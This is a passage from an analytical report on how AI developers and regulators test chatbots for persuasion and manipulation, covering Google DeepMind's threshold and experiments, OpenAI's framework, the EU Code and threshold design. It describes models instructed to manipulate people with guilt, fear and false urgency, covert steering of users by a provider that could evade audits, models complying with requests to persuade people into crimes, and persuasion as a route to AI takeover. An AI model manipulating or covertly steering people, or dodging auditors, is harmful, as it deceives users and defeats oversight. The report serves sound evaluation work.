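A Japanese experiment, *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), came closer to a live argument. One chatbot encouraged people to take up an activity while a second objected to what the first had just said. As the title indicates, the study mainly examined what people do when the second chatbot gives way. Researchers could easily use the same design to measure how much persuasion survives when the second chatbot doesn't give way, if they added a comparison group that heard the persuader alone.

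The follow-up surveys offer some indirect evidence on whether the effects survive opposing messages. Between the conversation and the second survey, participants went back to their usual news, friends and arguments, some of which must have contradicted the chatbot. The effect that remains after a month has therefore already survived ordinary opposition. A forecaster who reduces an effect for decay and then halves what remains for opposing messages, as in the invented tax example near the start, partly counts the same loss twice. The second reduction makes sense only for opposition beyond what participants met that month, such as a rival campaign that answers the chatbot directly.

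If both sides use chatbots, their effects could cancel out, but only if they are equally persuasive and reach the same number of equally persuadable people. Suppose each side's chatbot moves the people it talks to by 10 points, and one side reaches 10 per cent of voters while the other reaches 4 per cent. The average opinion then moves by:

*0.10 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.6 points*

This calculation assumes that the effects add up, which nobody has established for chatbots. The first or last speaker might have an advantage, or hearing one side might make people more resistant to the other. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning participants to hear a chatbot argue for a policy, one argue against it, both in either order, or neither. If the supporting chatbot alone moved opinion by 10 points and the opposing one alone by −8, people who heard both should end up about 2 points more supportive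 than they began. Any other result would show how far one-sided experiments mislead.

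## How AI developers and regulators now test for persuasion and manipulation

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how long its influence would last or how well that influence would hold up against opposing arguments. Google DeepMind has set a capability threshold for manipulation and runs experiments on people to see whether its models are close to it. OpenAI introduced persuasion as a risk category in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. The European Union counts harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models should assess, but lets them set their own limits.

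### Google DeepMind's threshold, clause by clause

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its manipulation threshold in September 2025, in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards. Version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April 2026, keeps the threshold but still labels it "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. Each part of the threshold's definition requires a different kind of evidence.

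| Wording | What it requires | What an experiment can show |
|---|---|---|
| "manipulative capabilities" | The model can influence people by getting around their reasoning | How far people changed and how often the model used manipulative techniques, but not whether the techniques caused the change |
| "systematically and substantially change" | Reliable, large effects | The size of the effect on participants, though the definition sets no minimum |
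| "beliefs and behavior" | Changes in both | Ratings, and small actions such as signing a petition |
| "in identified high stakes contexts" | Influence where mistakes are costly | Influence in a safe imitation of such a context |
| "over the course of interactions with the model" | Influence through conversation with the model itself | Usually the effect of one conversation |
| "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Serious harm in the world | Nothing directly |

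The fourth row is the first that involves a prediction. Researchers can't ethically let a chatbot persuade people to give up their savings, so they have to assume that someone who moves imaginary money on a chatbot's advice would also move real money.

The last row requires a much larger prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot raises the share of people who send money to a fraudster from 1 to 2 per cent, and that each victim loses £1,000. This adds 100 victims and £100,000 in losses if fraudsters use the chatbot on 10,000 people, but 100,000 victims and £100 million in losses if they use it on 10 million. An experiment would give the same result in both cases, so the verdict depends on a forecast of who will misuse the model and how many people they will reach.

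By "additional" harm, Google DeepMind means harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, so evaluators also have to forecast what the fraudster or propagandist would otherwise have used. A chatbot adds less harm if it replaces a skilled human caller than if it replaces a leaflet, unless it is cheap enough for the fraudster to approach many more people.

The threshold covers misuse by outsiders who use or steal a model. Google DeepMind judges that background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. The threshold doesn't address a company making its own assistant favour one side, which Velez and colleagues tested on the topic of universal basic income.

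### Warning levels and protection against theft

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below the capability threshold because a model could cross the capability threshold between full assessments. The company can base the alert threshold on test results, expert judgement or other information. When a model crosses it, Google DeepMind estimates how close the model is to the capability threshold, consulting outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response. This usually means adding safeguards, but if the company thinks the risk is acceptable and the capability threshold is still distant, it may move the alert threshold instead.

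It makes sense for a company to be able to move its alert threshold for manipulation, because nobody has enough evidence to set it correctly the first time. But because the threshold can move, outsiders learn little from a result "below the alert threshold" unless they know where the threshold is and whether the company has moved it.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. The tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the risk of a model undermining human control, but not manipulation. A model that could cause only this lower level of harm by manipulating people would therefore not trigger the framework's safeguards, although Google has other policies for lesser harms.

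Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+" for a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering. This level builds on the second level of a scale developed by the research organisation RAND, adding defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The company says stricter security would hold back innovation too much to be justified, because harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

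These reasons apply better to mass political persuasion than to targeted fraud. A propaganda campaign takes time and leaves traces, and warnings have reduced chatbots' influence in experiments, at least when people read them just beforehand. But an employee may give away a password in one conversation, before anybody can respond. A better reason for modest security is that attackers often don't need to steal a model's weights. In the British study, researchers trained a small public model until it was about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Google DeepMind accepts that protecting weights achieves less when similar models are already public.

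### What participants did in Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues describe the method behind the company's tests in detail. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three countries (Britain, the United States and India) and three subjects (public policy, finance and health), with 10,101 people in total.

In the policy experiments, participants discussed a real proposal from their own country, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. In the finance experiments, participants believed they were testing an investment platform and divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, participants chose between two food supplements, one faster or stronger and the other gentler. The researchers had invented the funds and the supplements.

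About a third of participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told this model not to deceive people or make things up. The rest turned over cards with short arguments on them. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures how much more the chatbot influenced people than one-sided reading did, rather than its whole effect.

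After giving their final opinion, participants could take actions that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, ask to see a financial or health adviser, or put part of a bonus towards a campaign group, an investment or a supplement. The campaign groups were also fictitious, and the researchers prohibited participants from leaving the browser window, so nobody could look them up. Outside an experiment, someone considering an unfamiliar fund could search for its name and find that it didn't exist.

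### What the odds ratios mean

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. In the finance experiments, 316 people who already leaned towards the manipulative chatbot's fund, or had no preference, moved strongly towards it, and 328 did not. Among comparable people who read cards, 99 did and 489 did not:

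*(316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) ≈ 4.76*

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The share who moved strongly rose from 17 to 49 per cent, or just under three times, so the odds ratio of 4.76 doesn't mean that the chatbot persuaded nearly five times as many people. The table gives the shares for the cards and for the chatbot with manipulative instructions, with the odds ratio in brackets.

| Subject | Strengthened an existing leaning | Switched sides | Gave up bonus money |
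|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% → 49% (4.76) | 35% → 65% (3.44) | 52% → 62% (1.52) |
| Public policy | 47% → 56% (1.46) | 31% → 49% (2.10) | 12% → 15% (1.25) |
| Health | 58% → 59% (1.04) | 46% → 55% (1.42) | 10% → 11% (1.16) |

The effect on decisions about money was statistically significant only in finance. Even there, people may not have followed the chatbot's recommendation. The study measured whether they staked their bonus on their final investment strategy, and the published definition of this measure doesn't require that strategy to favour the fund the chatbot had recommended. Some people may have staked their bonus simply because they felt more confident after a long conversation about investing.

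The two measures of opinion can also count a small change and ignore a large one. Someone who goes from 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale counts as having switched sides, but someone who starts at 60 must reach at least 80 to count as having strengthened their view, so a move to 79 counts as no change. This makes the results hard to compare with the average shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues report.

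### Do results from one subject or country predict another?

The researchers conclude that the chatbot was highly effective in finance, less so in public policy and least in health, and that results in one subject did not predict results in the others well. This supports testing several subjects, but the cards explain part of the pattern. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and strengthened the existing leanings of 58 per cent of readers, compared with 17 per cent for the finance cards.

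Without the comparison, the order of the three topics reverses for strengthened leanings. The manipulative chatbot strengthened the leanings of 59 per cent of people in health, 56 per cent in policy and 49 per cent in finance. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the unusually effective health cards could explain some of the difference. A developer that judged its model only by odds ratios could therefore make the model look safer by writing better cards.

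The chatbot may also have behaved differently in the health experiments. Participants rated it as less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive there, perhaps because Gemini's built-in caution about medical subjects made it stick to its instructions. When not instructed to manipulate, it strengthened fewer health preferences than the cards did (50 per cent against 58 per cent).

The evidence for differences between countries is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American samples differed from each other in only 5 of 12. But these tests compare how often people changed their minds or took an action, with the groups combined, not how much the chatbot added to the effect of the cards in each country. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action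 in the policy and health experiments, which could mean that the chatbot influenced them more or that they were more willing to sign and spend regardless of what they had read. The bonuses, policies and funds also varied by country.

To find out whether manipulation works differently in India, the researchers would need to test whether the gap between the chatbot and the cards differs there. Until someone runs that test, there is good reason not to assume that a British result applies to India, but no good estimate of how much the results would differ.

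### Manipulative techniques and their success

The researchers used another language model to search Gemini's responses in the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. It detected at least one technique in 30.3 per cent of responses when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent without those instructions.

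On policy, using these techniques more than three times as often had little visible benefit. The chatbot with manipulative instructions got 49 per cent of the people who disagreed with it to switch sides, compared with 46 per cent for the other chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger in the health experiments, at 55 per cent against 41 per cent. Manipulation may have been more useful there, but the researchers didn't count techniques in the health conversations because they had checked the automated judge only on policy.

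Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in conversations where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show which techniques work, because a chatbot may turn to guilt when the person is already resisting.

The judge agreed with experts on 95 per cent of clear examples. On a harder set of borderline responses, it agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time. In a small follow-up, experts agreed slightly more with the judge than with the lay raters, but did not agree much with either. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as exaggerating a danger on subjects such as health policy.

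When another model simulated the participant, manipulative techniques appeared in 64.5 per cent of responses with instructions to manipulate and 22.3 per cent without them, more than twice the rates with human participants. Simulated users are cheap and can't be harmed, but a developer that relied on them would overestimate how often its model manipulates people and wouldn't learn whether the manipulation works.

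### How a result became a verdict on Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) used a smaller version of these experiments to support the model's release in November. Of 610 British participants on Prolific, 421 talked to a chatbot and 189 read cards. The experiment measured whether they signed petitions and donated to a cause. Four months later, the paper by Akbulut and colleagues reported results for finance, where the chatbot had its largest advantage over the cards.

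Gemini 3 Pro changed opinions and behaviour more than the cards on most measures. It also used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models' effects on people did not differ significantly. Google DeepMind reported that the results "did not near alert thresholds" and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the capability threshold.

The verdict depended on the model's effect on people. Google DeepMind explains that the threshold concerns misuse, so whether manipulative techniques work matters more than how often a model uses them. This follows from the threshold's wording, but it means a model could use such techniques more and more often without coming any closer to the threshold.

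The report doesn't give the alert threshold as a number, so readers can see that Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards but not by how much it would have had to beat them to reach the threshold. The cybersecurity section is easier to follow. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. It then solved none of 13 more realistic challenges from start to finish, which Google DeepMind took as confirmation that it was below the capability threshold.

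The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro also offers little reassurance. If the older model was already dangerous, a similar newer one would be too. The test could have missed a sizeable improvement. If each model talked to 421 people, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points in an outcome near 50 per cent. If the 421 were divided between the two models, the difference would have to be about 14 points for the same chance of detection. By comparison, the chatbot's advantage over the cards in the later policy experiments was between 3 and 18 points.

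Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on extremism and threats to democracy and found few overtly harmful replies. This is evidence of what the model will write, but the test did not measure whether readers would believe it.

In the same report, Google DeepMind describes a shift from looking mainly at capability in isolation towards judging expected harm in the real world. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did better on some of the relevant tests but did not reach the threshold under the revised framework, which the company considers better calibrated to real harm. A revised forecast of harm can lower a model's official risk level even if its capabilities stay the same, and forecasts about manipulation rest on thinner evidence than most.

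The manipulation section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, is about 14 pages long, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. The section has separate parts on threat models, drawing out the model's full abilities, and independent testing.

### OpenAI's persuasion category and its removal

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own. It rated each on four levels of risk.

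| Level | How persuasive the model is |
|---|---|
| Low | Like ineffective writing, such as poor-quality spam |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as a good news article |
| High | Like a person or outlet that can change opinion across a country, such as a presidential nominee |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests |

OpenAI committed to releasing a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place. It rated o1 as medium, based partly on the test on old Reddit posts.

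The first three levels compare a model with human persuaders, so an evaluator could apply them without forecasting how much harm the model would do. But the comparison is hard to make at the level that mattered most, where the human is a presidential nominee. Nobody has measured how much a nominee would shift a reader's views in a ten-minute text conversation, and much of a nominee's influence comes from fame and a large audience. AI has since beaten champion debaters in typed conversation, but that doesn't show that it could match a nominee's influence.

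OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025. The new version reserved the strictest procedures for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. The company used "severe" to mean harm such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

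Political persuasion does fit those criteria badly, because it is an old activity, its effects build gradually, and people can change their minds back. OpenAI's alternative measures also address who uses a model and for what, which is sensible if reaching an audience is harder than producing a persuasive message. But a ban on campaigning works only against campaigns that OpenAI can identify, and fraudsters ignore such rules.

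Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who formerly led the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Chen and colleagues later found that newer chatbots were more persuasive than campaign videos, which an older model had only matched. This supports Etzioni on the trend, but doesn't show that the trend had caused harm on the scale OpenAI requires. The stronger objection is that when OpenAI dropped the category, it also dropped its commitment to measure persuasion before each release. OpenAI announced another rewrite of the framework in August 2026.

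### What the European Union asks for

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative practices. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when these practices cause significant harm or are likely to. Experimenters can't deliberately cause significant harm to test whether a model is capable of it, so the paper uses small, staged losses instead.

The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could affect society on a large scale. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four such risks: harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

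The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. It mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, and singles out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

The Code's definition is broader than what Google DeepMind tests. It would cover a campaign that used a model to write thousands of personalised advertisements. Akbulut and colleagues studied only models that talk to people directly, and say their tests don't cover AI as a tool for producing propaganda. The Code's definition also covers both an election campaign and an adviser who misleads one minister.

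For each systemic risk, developers who sign the Code have to gather outside information such as research and records of past incidents, test the model, work out how it could lead to harm, and estimate the harm's likelihood and severity. They also have to keep monitoring the model after release. Evaluations under the Code should have external validity, so signatories have to consider whether results from paid participants hold for ordinary users.

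The Code doesn't specify how large an effect on opinion is too large. Each developer defines its own measurable risk levels and decides which are acceptable, subject to the Commission's supervision. Two companies could therefore get the same result from the same experiment and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, while both following the Code.

### Other developers and outside tests

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, next to cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic has been more hesitant. It published its own study of how persuasive Claude's written arguments were in April 2024. But in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its capability thresholds, it said that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include among its commitments.

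Outside researchers have also tested whether models will agree to persuade people of harmful things. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that many leading models readily complied with requests to persuade others to commit crimes. It also found that GPT and Claude models later improved, while Gemini models got worse.

Refusals can reduce misuse even if a model would be very persuasive when it complied. Under its framework, Google DeepMind considers safeguards as well as capability when deciding whether to release a model that has reached a threshold. Its Gemini 4 Argon report has sections on how well the model's safeguards work against cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, but no equivalent section for manipulation.

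## How thresholds should use the results

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro gave no figure for its alert threshold, and the EU's Code of Practice lets each developer choose its own limits. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, urged OpenAI in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. Anyone setting a numerical threshold first has to decide what it should measure.

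### Four possible triggers

The simplest rule would require safeguards whenever a model's effect in conversations with paid participants exceeds a set size. The Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed something close to this in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which recommended a "yellow line", or early-warning level, at a success rate of about 60 per cent in persuasive dialogues. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded that level, with a success rate of 63.1 per cent in conversations with people.

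A laboratory trigger is quick to apply and doesn't require evaluators to guess how many people a model will reach. It is also cautious about mass influence, because even if everyone had the conversation tested, the average change across the population would be no larger than the average change in the experiment. But this holds only if the participants are at least as easy to persuade as the public, and the experiment gives no upper limit on what months of contact or a fraudster's lies could do.

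The threshold's main weakness is that most leading models may cross it. When the Shanghai researchers had models try to persuade another AI, nearly every model crossed it, with success rates above 80 per cent. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), who updated the report in February, found that newer reasoning models were even more persuasive. A threshold that every model crosses doesn't help a developer decide which models need stronger safeguards.

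Regulators could instead set the threshold on a model's expected effect across a population, which is closer to the harm they want to prevent. A moderately persuasive model used by half the country might then fail, even though a very persuasive model with no users would pass. Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure how often persuasive content reaches users as well as how persuasive it is.

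A developer has to decide whether to release a model before the exposure data exist. It can look up how often people discuss elections with its current assistant, but it can't know what a campaign or a fraudster will build with the new model. If it publishes the weights, it may never find out. Exposure can also change quickly. On Claude, for example, the share of American conversations about elections rose tenfold between late September and Election Day.

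The argument for setting separate thresholds for each use and country is that results from one are a poor guide to another. Chatbots won over far more voters in Canada and Poland than in the United States, and Gemini's advantage over written cards was much larger in finance than in health. But testing every combination would be expensive. Akbulut and colleagues needed 10,101 participants to cover three subjects in three countries. Covering those subjects in all 27 EU countries with experiments of the same size would take 81 experiments and about 91,000 participants for each model. If every test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless model would set off about four. A cheaper compromise would be to test each use separately but add countries only where the model has many users or an election is near.

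The remaining option is to trigger safeguards based on how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues point out that evaluators can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release. If manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, its frequency alone can also justify acting. xAI has used a roughly similar rule. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% before release on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. The review found no clear sign that this limit was based on an analysis of how harm might occur.

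A manipulation rate is a poor measure of danger. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, a model instructed to manipulate used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as one without that instruction, but it did not clearly persuade more people. A model could also be dangerously persuasive while using only accurate arguments.

The rate of manipulation also depends heavily on the task. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models in 13,590 simulated scenarios and ranked them on each of five tasks. The rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055. The model that manipulated most when arguing for false claims in a debate manipulated least as a seller answering a buyer's questions. Scoring may explain some of this mismatch, because the debate score counted how often simulated jurors changed their beliefs,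 while the sales score counted misleading or false answers. Correlations based on six models are also imprecise. Still, a developer can't assume that a model that meets a limit on one benchmark will behave as well on other tasks. A limit on manipulation makes more sense as a standard of conduct for every product than as an estimate of how much harm a model could do.

### A five-point threshold, applied twice

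Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that changes support for a policy by at least 5 percentage points. In the UBI experiment, the model would need the safeguards if judged by the open conversation, which moved support by 21 points, but not if judged by eight weeks of stealth persuasion, which moved it by 1 point. The 95 per cent confidence interval is entirely above 5 points for the open conversation (16.9 to 24.9) and entirely below it for the stealth assistant (−1.6 to 3.7), so sampling error can't explain the disagreement.

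Both verdicts can be right, because they concern different dangers. The 21-point result is relevant when someone can get people to discuss UBI with a chatbot. The 1-point result is relevant when a company slips remarks about UBI into an assistant people use for other things. A threshold in percentage points therefore means little until the regulator specifies the threat. The threshold also has to be large enough for a study to test. The 1-point result would not establish whether the effect exceeds a 3-point threshold, because its confidence interval includes 3.

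The two results don't establish a general discount, such as dividing every laboratory effect by 21, because the ratio between them depends on the unit. In standard deviations, the stealth effect was about a tenth of the open one. The table applies several possible discounts to a laboratory effect of 20 points.

| Source of the discount | Share of the effect that remains | What would remain of 20 points |
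|---|---|---|
| UBI, percentage points | 5% | 1 |
| UBI, standard deviations | 9% | 2 |
| UBI, people who began as supporters | 5% | 1 |
| UBI, people who began as opponents | 26% | 5 |
| Book shopping, hidden compared with open persuasion | 50% | 10 |
| Experts' guesses for video advertisements | 1–60% (median 14%) | 0.2–12 (median 3) |

Whether a model exceeded a 5-point threshold would depend on which discount was used. The discounts differ because they account for different things. The UBI ratio reflects how few openings there were, how short the remarks were and how much time passed before the final survey. The book experiment took place entirely in a study, and its ratio reflects only how much less persuasive the chatbot was when it hid its intent. The experts whom Chen and colleagues surveyed were thinking of people who ignore an advertisement while it plays.

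Even for stealth persuasion about UBI, the discount depends on which laboratory result the evaluator starts from. The same kind of open conversation had a larger effect on participants recruited through Prolific, where a developer would probably run its test. The stealth effect is only 4 to 6 per cent of that larger effect.

### Three threats and what the laboratory can tell about them

Multiplying the share exposed by the effect on those exposed is useful for every threat, but the uncertain terms differ.

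| Threat | Exposure | Effect on those exposed | How close a paid conversation comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass election influence | Very uncertain | Varies with the race | Fairly close for people who agree to talk |
| A provider covertly steering users | Depends on the subject and the product | Small in the one field trial | Not close, because the chatbot argues openly |
| Fraud or pressure on a decision-maker | High, because the attacker picks the targets | Almost unknown | Close in form, but not in what is at stake |

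For an election, a forecaster needs every term. Exposure might be 0.9 per cent, the share of Wisconsin voters who replied to a campaign's AI texts, or 8 per cent if someone controlled all the assistants that Americans consult about the election. The effect on vote choice might be 2 percentage points, as in the American experiment, or 10, as among people in Canada and Poland who had preferred someone else. Somewhere between 26 and 57 per cent of it might last a month, judging by the follow-up surveys. The lowest and highest forecasts are:

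*0.009 × 2 × 0.26 ≈ 0.005 percentage points*

*0.08 × 10 × 0.57 ≈ 0.46 percentage points*

The second is about a hundred times the first. Exposure, or how many people would talk to the chatbot, accounts for a factor of nine, the immediate effect for five and persistence for about two. Another persuasion experiment could narrow the ranges for the immediate effect and persistence, but exposure is the largest source of uncertainty, and only data on real use can reduce it.

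A provider that covertly steers its users can partly control exposure. It can redesign the home page, as Velez and colleagues did, or promote something users already ask about, such as a product. A trial in an ordinary assistant is a much better guide to this threat than an open conversation, although there has been only one such trial so far.

Whatever the size of the effect, a threshold that a company applies to itself offers little protection when the company is the suspect. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders audit chatbots by sending the same prompts repeatedly and looking for new, more political answers. Their stealth assistant raised UBI in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. If an auditor's conversations were similar, 133 of them would be enough to make at least one mention very likely:

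*1 − 0.966¹³³ ≈ 0.99*

That is a small number for an automated audit, but the auditor would not know to look for UBI. An assistant that only left out inconvenient facts would also be harder to catch than one that kept mentioning a policy. The company might also recognise the auditor's account and give it the unmodified assistant.

In fraud, or when pressuring a single decision-maker, the attacker chooses whom to approach. It hardly matters whether the persuasive effect fades if the victim sends the money during the conversation. The biggest unknown is how often a chatbot could get people to do something that seriously harms their own interests. Experiments with paid participants resemble these attacks in that one person gives a chatbot their full attention, but risking a £1 bonus is very different from approving a company payment. The average shift in opinion is also the wrong measure when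 one success in 20 attempts may be enough.

Some ways of influencing an official would not register on an opinion scale. For Linch, persuasion includes changing what people expect others to do. A general who comes to believe that all the other generals support a coup might join without thinking any better of it.

Evaluators could test this threat more realistically by working with employers. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who falls for them. With the employer's agreement, researchers could add a chatbot that replies to questions and asks for a harmless code that looks confidential. They could then count how many employees hand it over, and test whether requiring a colleague's approval prevents most of these disclosures.

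### False alarms and missed dangers

After a false alarm, a developer might delay a useful model, pay for security it doesn't need, or train the model to refuse persuasive tasks. Such refusals would also restrict good uses, since a chatbot needs much the same ability to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory as to argue for a bad policy.

Linch is more worried about missing a danger. Linch thinks superhuman persuasion could help an AI take power, and that even without a takeover it could leave people with false beliefs that make them worse at managing the arrival of more powerful systems. Linch ranks it among the most important capabilities to worry about, and thinks many people in AI safety treat it as one of many concerns. But Linch has come to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI research is fully automated.

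The balance between the two errors depends on the price of the safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring a model for misuse costs £2 million and would prevent half of a possible £100 million harm. The monitoring is worth its price if the probability of the harm is above:

*2 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 4 per cent*

If the harm were £10 billion, a probability of 0.04 per cent would be enough to justify a cheap safeguard. If withholding the model cost £500 million in lost benefits and also prevented half of the harm, it would be justified only above 10 per cent. So a laboratory result too weak to justify blocking a release can still justify monitoring, stricter rules for political customers or an outside audit. Nobody has reliable values for these probabilities, which is a reason to set a low threshold for cheap safeguards and a higher one, based on better evidence, for expensive safeguards.

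The lower threshold also needs a margin. Google DeepMind accepts that its evaluations have to be conservative because other people may try harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities. In the British study, persuasion training added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models, so an alert threshold for a model with public weights should allow for at least that much.

### What the model should have to beat

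Whether a model exceeds a threshold can depend as much on the baseline as on the setting. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for lower tuition fees for immigrants by 22.4 percentage points compared with a control group that saw no persuasive message. That was 8.9 points more than a campaign advertisement and 1.5 points more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude would exceed a 5-point threshold against the control group or the advertisement, but not against Gemini.

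Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Once a model reaches the manipulation threshold, the company also considers what other public models can do, reasoning that a release adds little risk if equally capable and less protected models are already available. This is sensible for a single decision, but it can understate the combined risk of several releases. If five companies in turn each release a model 2 points more persuasive than the last, each release looks minor, but the public ends up with a model 10 points more persuasive than the one available before the first release.

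Comparing the model with skilled humans shows whether it can do something that money could not already buy. This comparison misses scale, because a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once and a canvasser only one. Static text is a cheap baseline that is easy to standardise, but better text makes the model look weaker, as with Google DeepMind's health cards.

A good test would always report the effect against a group that received no persuasive message, which keeps results comparable from year to year. Evaluators could add a second comparison, against whatever the attacker would otherwise have used. A campaign would otherwise have run an advertisement, a fraudster would have used a human caller, and a company steering its users would have offered the same assistant without the hidden instruction.

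### Whether laboratory rankings would hold in the field

Even if a developer uses laboratory experiments only to rank models, not to estimate the size of the effect, the ranking can depend on the instructions the models receive. In the August experiment, the ranking was fairly stable across the two issues. Claude Sonnet 4 came first and Gemini 2.5 Flash second on both, and only GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 changed places. But GPT-4.1 was the second most persuasive of the four with a plain prompt and the least persuasive with one that told it to supply information.

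No field trial has tested whether models keep the same order of persuasiveness in everyday use. Velez and colleagues came close, because their assistant could run on either DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. Claude had the larger effect in the Prolific trial, and in simulated openings for UBI it argued its assigned side 53 times out of 60, compared with 45 for DeepSeek. But participants in the field experiment chose which model to use, and only 28 per cent tried Claude at all during the eight weeks, so the results can't show which model was more persuasive there.

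Models may rank somewhat differently on stealth persuasion than on open argument. Open argument rewards a model that can write long, dense replies. Stealth persuasion also requires it to notice an opening, keep its remark short and avoid annoying the user, so a model that excels at open argument may be clumsy at this.

Judging by the precision of the UBI experiment, a trial would need about 11,000 respondents per model to distinguish stealth effects of 0.034 and 0.051 SD, even though the second effect is 50% larger. Field trials of a practical size can show whether covert persuasion is roughly as weak as it was for UBI or several times stronger, but they can't rank this year's models.

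### A quick test first, field evidence later

Field trials are also slow. The first participants in the UBI experiment enrolled on 22 June 2026, and the last answered the final survey on 1 October, 101 days later. The paper came out on 25 November. Developers release models much faster. Between August and November 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new leading models, and Chen and colleagues had to run a second survey experiment to keep up. Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 4.5, within weeks.

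Money is a smaller obstacle. Velez and colleagues offered each participant $4 a week for eight weeks and $10 for the final survey, which comes to at most about $127,000 in total. Recruitment, the weekly surveys and building the assistant cost extra, but a large AI company already has an assistant and millions of users.

These limits suggest a two-stage scheme. A quick dialogue test would serve as the alert threshold for each new model. For the higher capability threshold, evaluators would estimate the harm from each threat using periodic field trials, product usage data, and outside audits. Google DeepMind's framework could accommodate this, since it already separates the two thresholds and provides for monitoring after release.

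The first stage has to be fast, but evaluators should still try several prompts and subjects, include people who start out opposed, and measure an action as well as any change in opinion. Asking raters how persuasive a message seems, as OpenAI did for o1, is a weak substitute for measuring that change. Chen and colleagues (2025) note that such ratings rarely correlate with a message's actual effect.

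This stage could also include a covert test. The experiment in which the assistant secretly favoured social media took only nine days (21 to 29 July) because the participants had already enrolled. A developer that kept a standing panel of volunteers could repeat such a test for each important release.

Evaluators would not have to start the second stage from scratch for every model. How often people ask about elections, or give an assistant an opening to mention a policy, depends more on the users and the product than on the model. A yearly trial could estimate these rates, and evaluators could update them with usage data, more often near an election. When a new model crossed the alert threshold, evaluators would combine its laboratory results with the latest field evidence for each threat, rather than apply one discount to all threats.

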